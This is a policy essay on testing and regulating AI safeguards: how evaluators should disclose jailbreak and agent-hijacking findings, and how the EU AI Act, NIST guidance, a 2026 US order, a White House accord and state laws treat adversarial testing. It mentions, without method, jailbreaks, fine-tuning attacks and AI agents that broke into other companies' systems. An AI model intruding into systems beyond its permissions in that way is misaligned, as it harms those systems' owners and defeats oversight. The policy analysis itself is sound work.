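Evaluators of open models should report their results separately from their attack methods. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's refusals needs to know how often they fail, against what family of attack and after how much effort, but it doesn't need the text of the attack. Outsiders can't check the claim if the text is withheld, but the evaluator can ask a second team to reproduce the attack in confidence. Withholding a method that is already widely available online achieves little.

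Agent hijacking needs different treatment because the victims are the model's users, who can defend themselves if they know about the attack. A company can limit which tools its agent may use or add its own filter. Evaluators could give the details to hosts and large users first and publish a general description later. They should also warn providers of similar hosted models, because the same attack may work on those models and the providers can still fix them.

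Before a model's weights are released, an evaluator's findings are most useful to the developer, who can still change the model. The two should agree in advance on a date when the evaluator may publish a summary, whatever the developer decides. Otherwise, the developer could receive bad results and release the model anyway without telling its users about them.

Some developers keep a little influence after release through their licences. Just Security reports that companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use that agreement to require filters or a repaired version. The agreement would not affect someone who runs the model privately and ignores the licence.

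### What current rules require

**The EU AI Act**, adopted in 2024, has the most extensive requirements. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act doesn't define adversarial testing or mention attacks that adapt. A provider could argue that testing against a fixed list of jailbreaks satisfies the wording, although it would struggle to justify calling that method state of the art.

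The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the most powerful open models face the same testing duty as hosted ones. Models whose licences carry commercial restrictions, such as Kimi K3, may not qualify for the exemption even if they pose no systemic risk.

**The EU's Code of Practice**, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They are supposed to consider how they will release the model, and to elicit its abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These commitments amount to adaptive testing, and for open weights they imply a tamper test.

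Requiring companies to test their models doesn't automatically give the regulator access before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to its Mythos model, which had launched in April. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for such models started only that August.

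**Misuse guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** recommends that red teams try to get past a developer's safeguards as a real attacker might, which also comes close to adaptive testing. NIST issued the guidance as a draft in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. NIST can't make anyone follow its guidance, but the guidance can become binding in other ways. Its rules for protecting sensitive government information, for example, began as voluntary and are now a condition of defence contracts, according to Just Security.

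**The US executive order of 2 June 2026**, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It doesn't mention testing safeguards, adaptively or otherwise.

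The length and secrecy of the review were both disputed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Classified questions have the advantage of being harder for developers to train their models on, but the rules for the process could still be public.

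**The White House accord of September 2026** is a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its main parts as internal controls, a dedicated team to manage them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended.

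The companies agreed on dates in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The controls respond to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems that year, which is a different problem from a user with a jailbreak. An auditor could ask to see adaptive tests of misuse safeguards,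 but the published commitments don't require any. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House did not announce a means of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding".

**State laws** mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents. They choose their own tests, but the state can fine them for not following their own framework, so a promise of adaptive testing in the framework is legally enforceable. This gives cautious companies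 a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it require testing? | Does it require adaptive testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for models with systemic risk | It requires adversarial testing but doesn't define it |
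| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Yes | In substance, including attacks by fine-tuning |
| NIST draft guidance | No | It recommends testing | In substance, as a recommendation |
| US executive order | No | It offers tests of hacking ability | No |
| White House accord | No | It calls for monitoring and outside audits | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes | They require developers to disclose their approach | Only if the developer's own framework does |

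### The argument over binding standards

Developers are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when keeping it is expensive. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak a week before launch will lose customers by waiting if its competitors don't have to wait. A rule that applies to all developers removes much of that disadvantage. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that reducing AI's risks will take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Another argument for requiring tests of open-weight models is that regulators can't order a recall if a developer releases one untested.

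For large developers, cost is a weak objection to this testing, though it is the usual one. Biology experts spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5. At an assumed $200 an hour, their work would have cost $76,000, about 2% of the roughly $4 million it took to train the much smaller gpt-oss-120b. The delay matters more to large developers than the cost, but a rule that applied to every developer would at least delay them all equally.

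The objection is much stronger for small developers. A start-up that spends $5,000 adapting somebody else's open model can't pay for a $76,000 campaign. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue, like those in the EU and California, exempt most small firms, but they could also miss one that makes a powerful model more dangerous, for instance by training it on specialist biology. A better rule would require cheap checks from everyone, such as replaying public jailbreaks and testing for dangerous abilities, and a full adaptive campaign only if the results are worrying.

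Models released abroad are the hardest to regulate. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and an American law would not have obliged Moonshot to delay Kimi K3. If strict rules made American companies stop publishing weights, users might switch to foreign models with weaker safeguards. Just Security accepts that a ban can't recall downloaded copies and proposes concentrating on cloud providers, coding platforms and software vendors. Those companies currently promise little. Microsoft, for example, states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A duty on hosts would apply equally to American and Chinese models and protect ordinary customers, but it would not affect a capable group with its own hardware.

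The same article suggests that a model would count as safe if it passed agreed standards for jailbreaks, hijacking and other weaknesses. That is too optimistic if the standards are fixed tests, because developers would train their models to pass them. Legislators would do better to specify who attacks the model, with what access and for how long, and what the testers may publish. The attacks can then change every month without a new law.

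Such a law also needs people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework on these grounds, because it doesn't spell out the prerequisites for its audits and evaluations of severe risks. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI test models regularly. Without that capacity, mandatory review could create a backlog or be reduced to self-reporting by developers.

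One narrow rule for open weights would avoid many of these difficulties. Developers of the most capable models would give an institute the final files 30 days before public release, the same period as in the American order but counted back from release. That would leave time for a basic tamper test and a first attempt at malicious fine-tuning. The EU could apply the rule to foreign developers that want to offer their models in Europe, although a developer willing to give up that market could still publish elsewhere.
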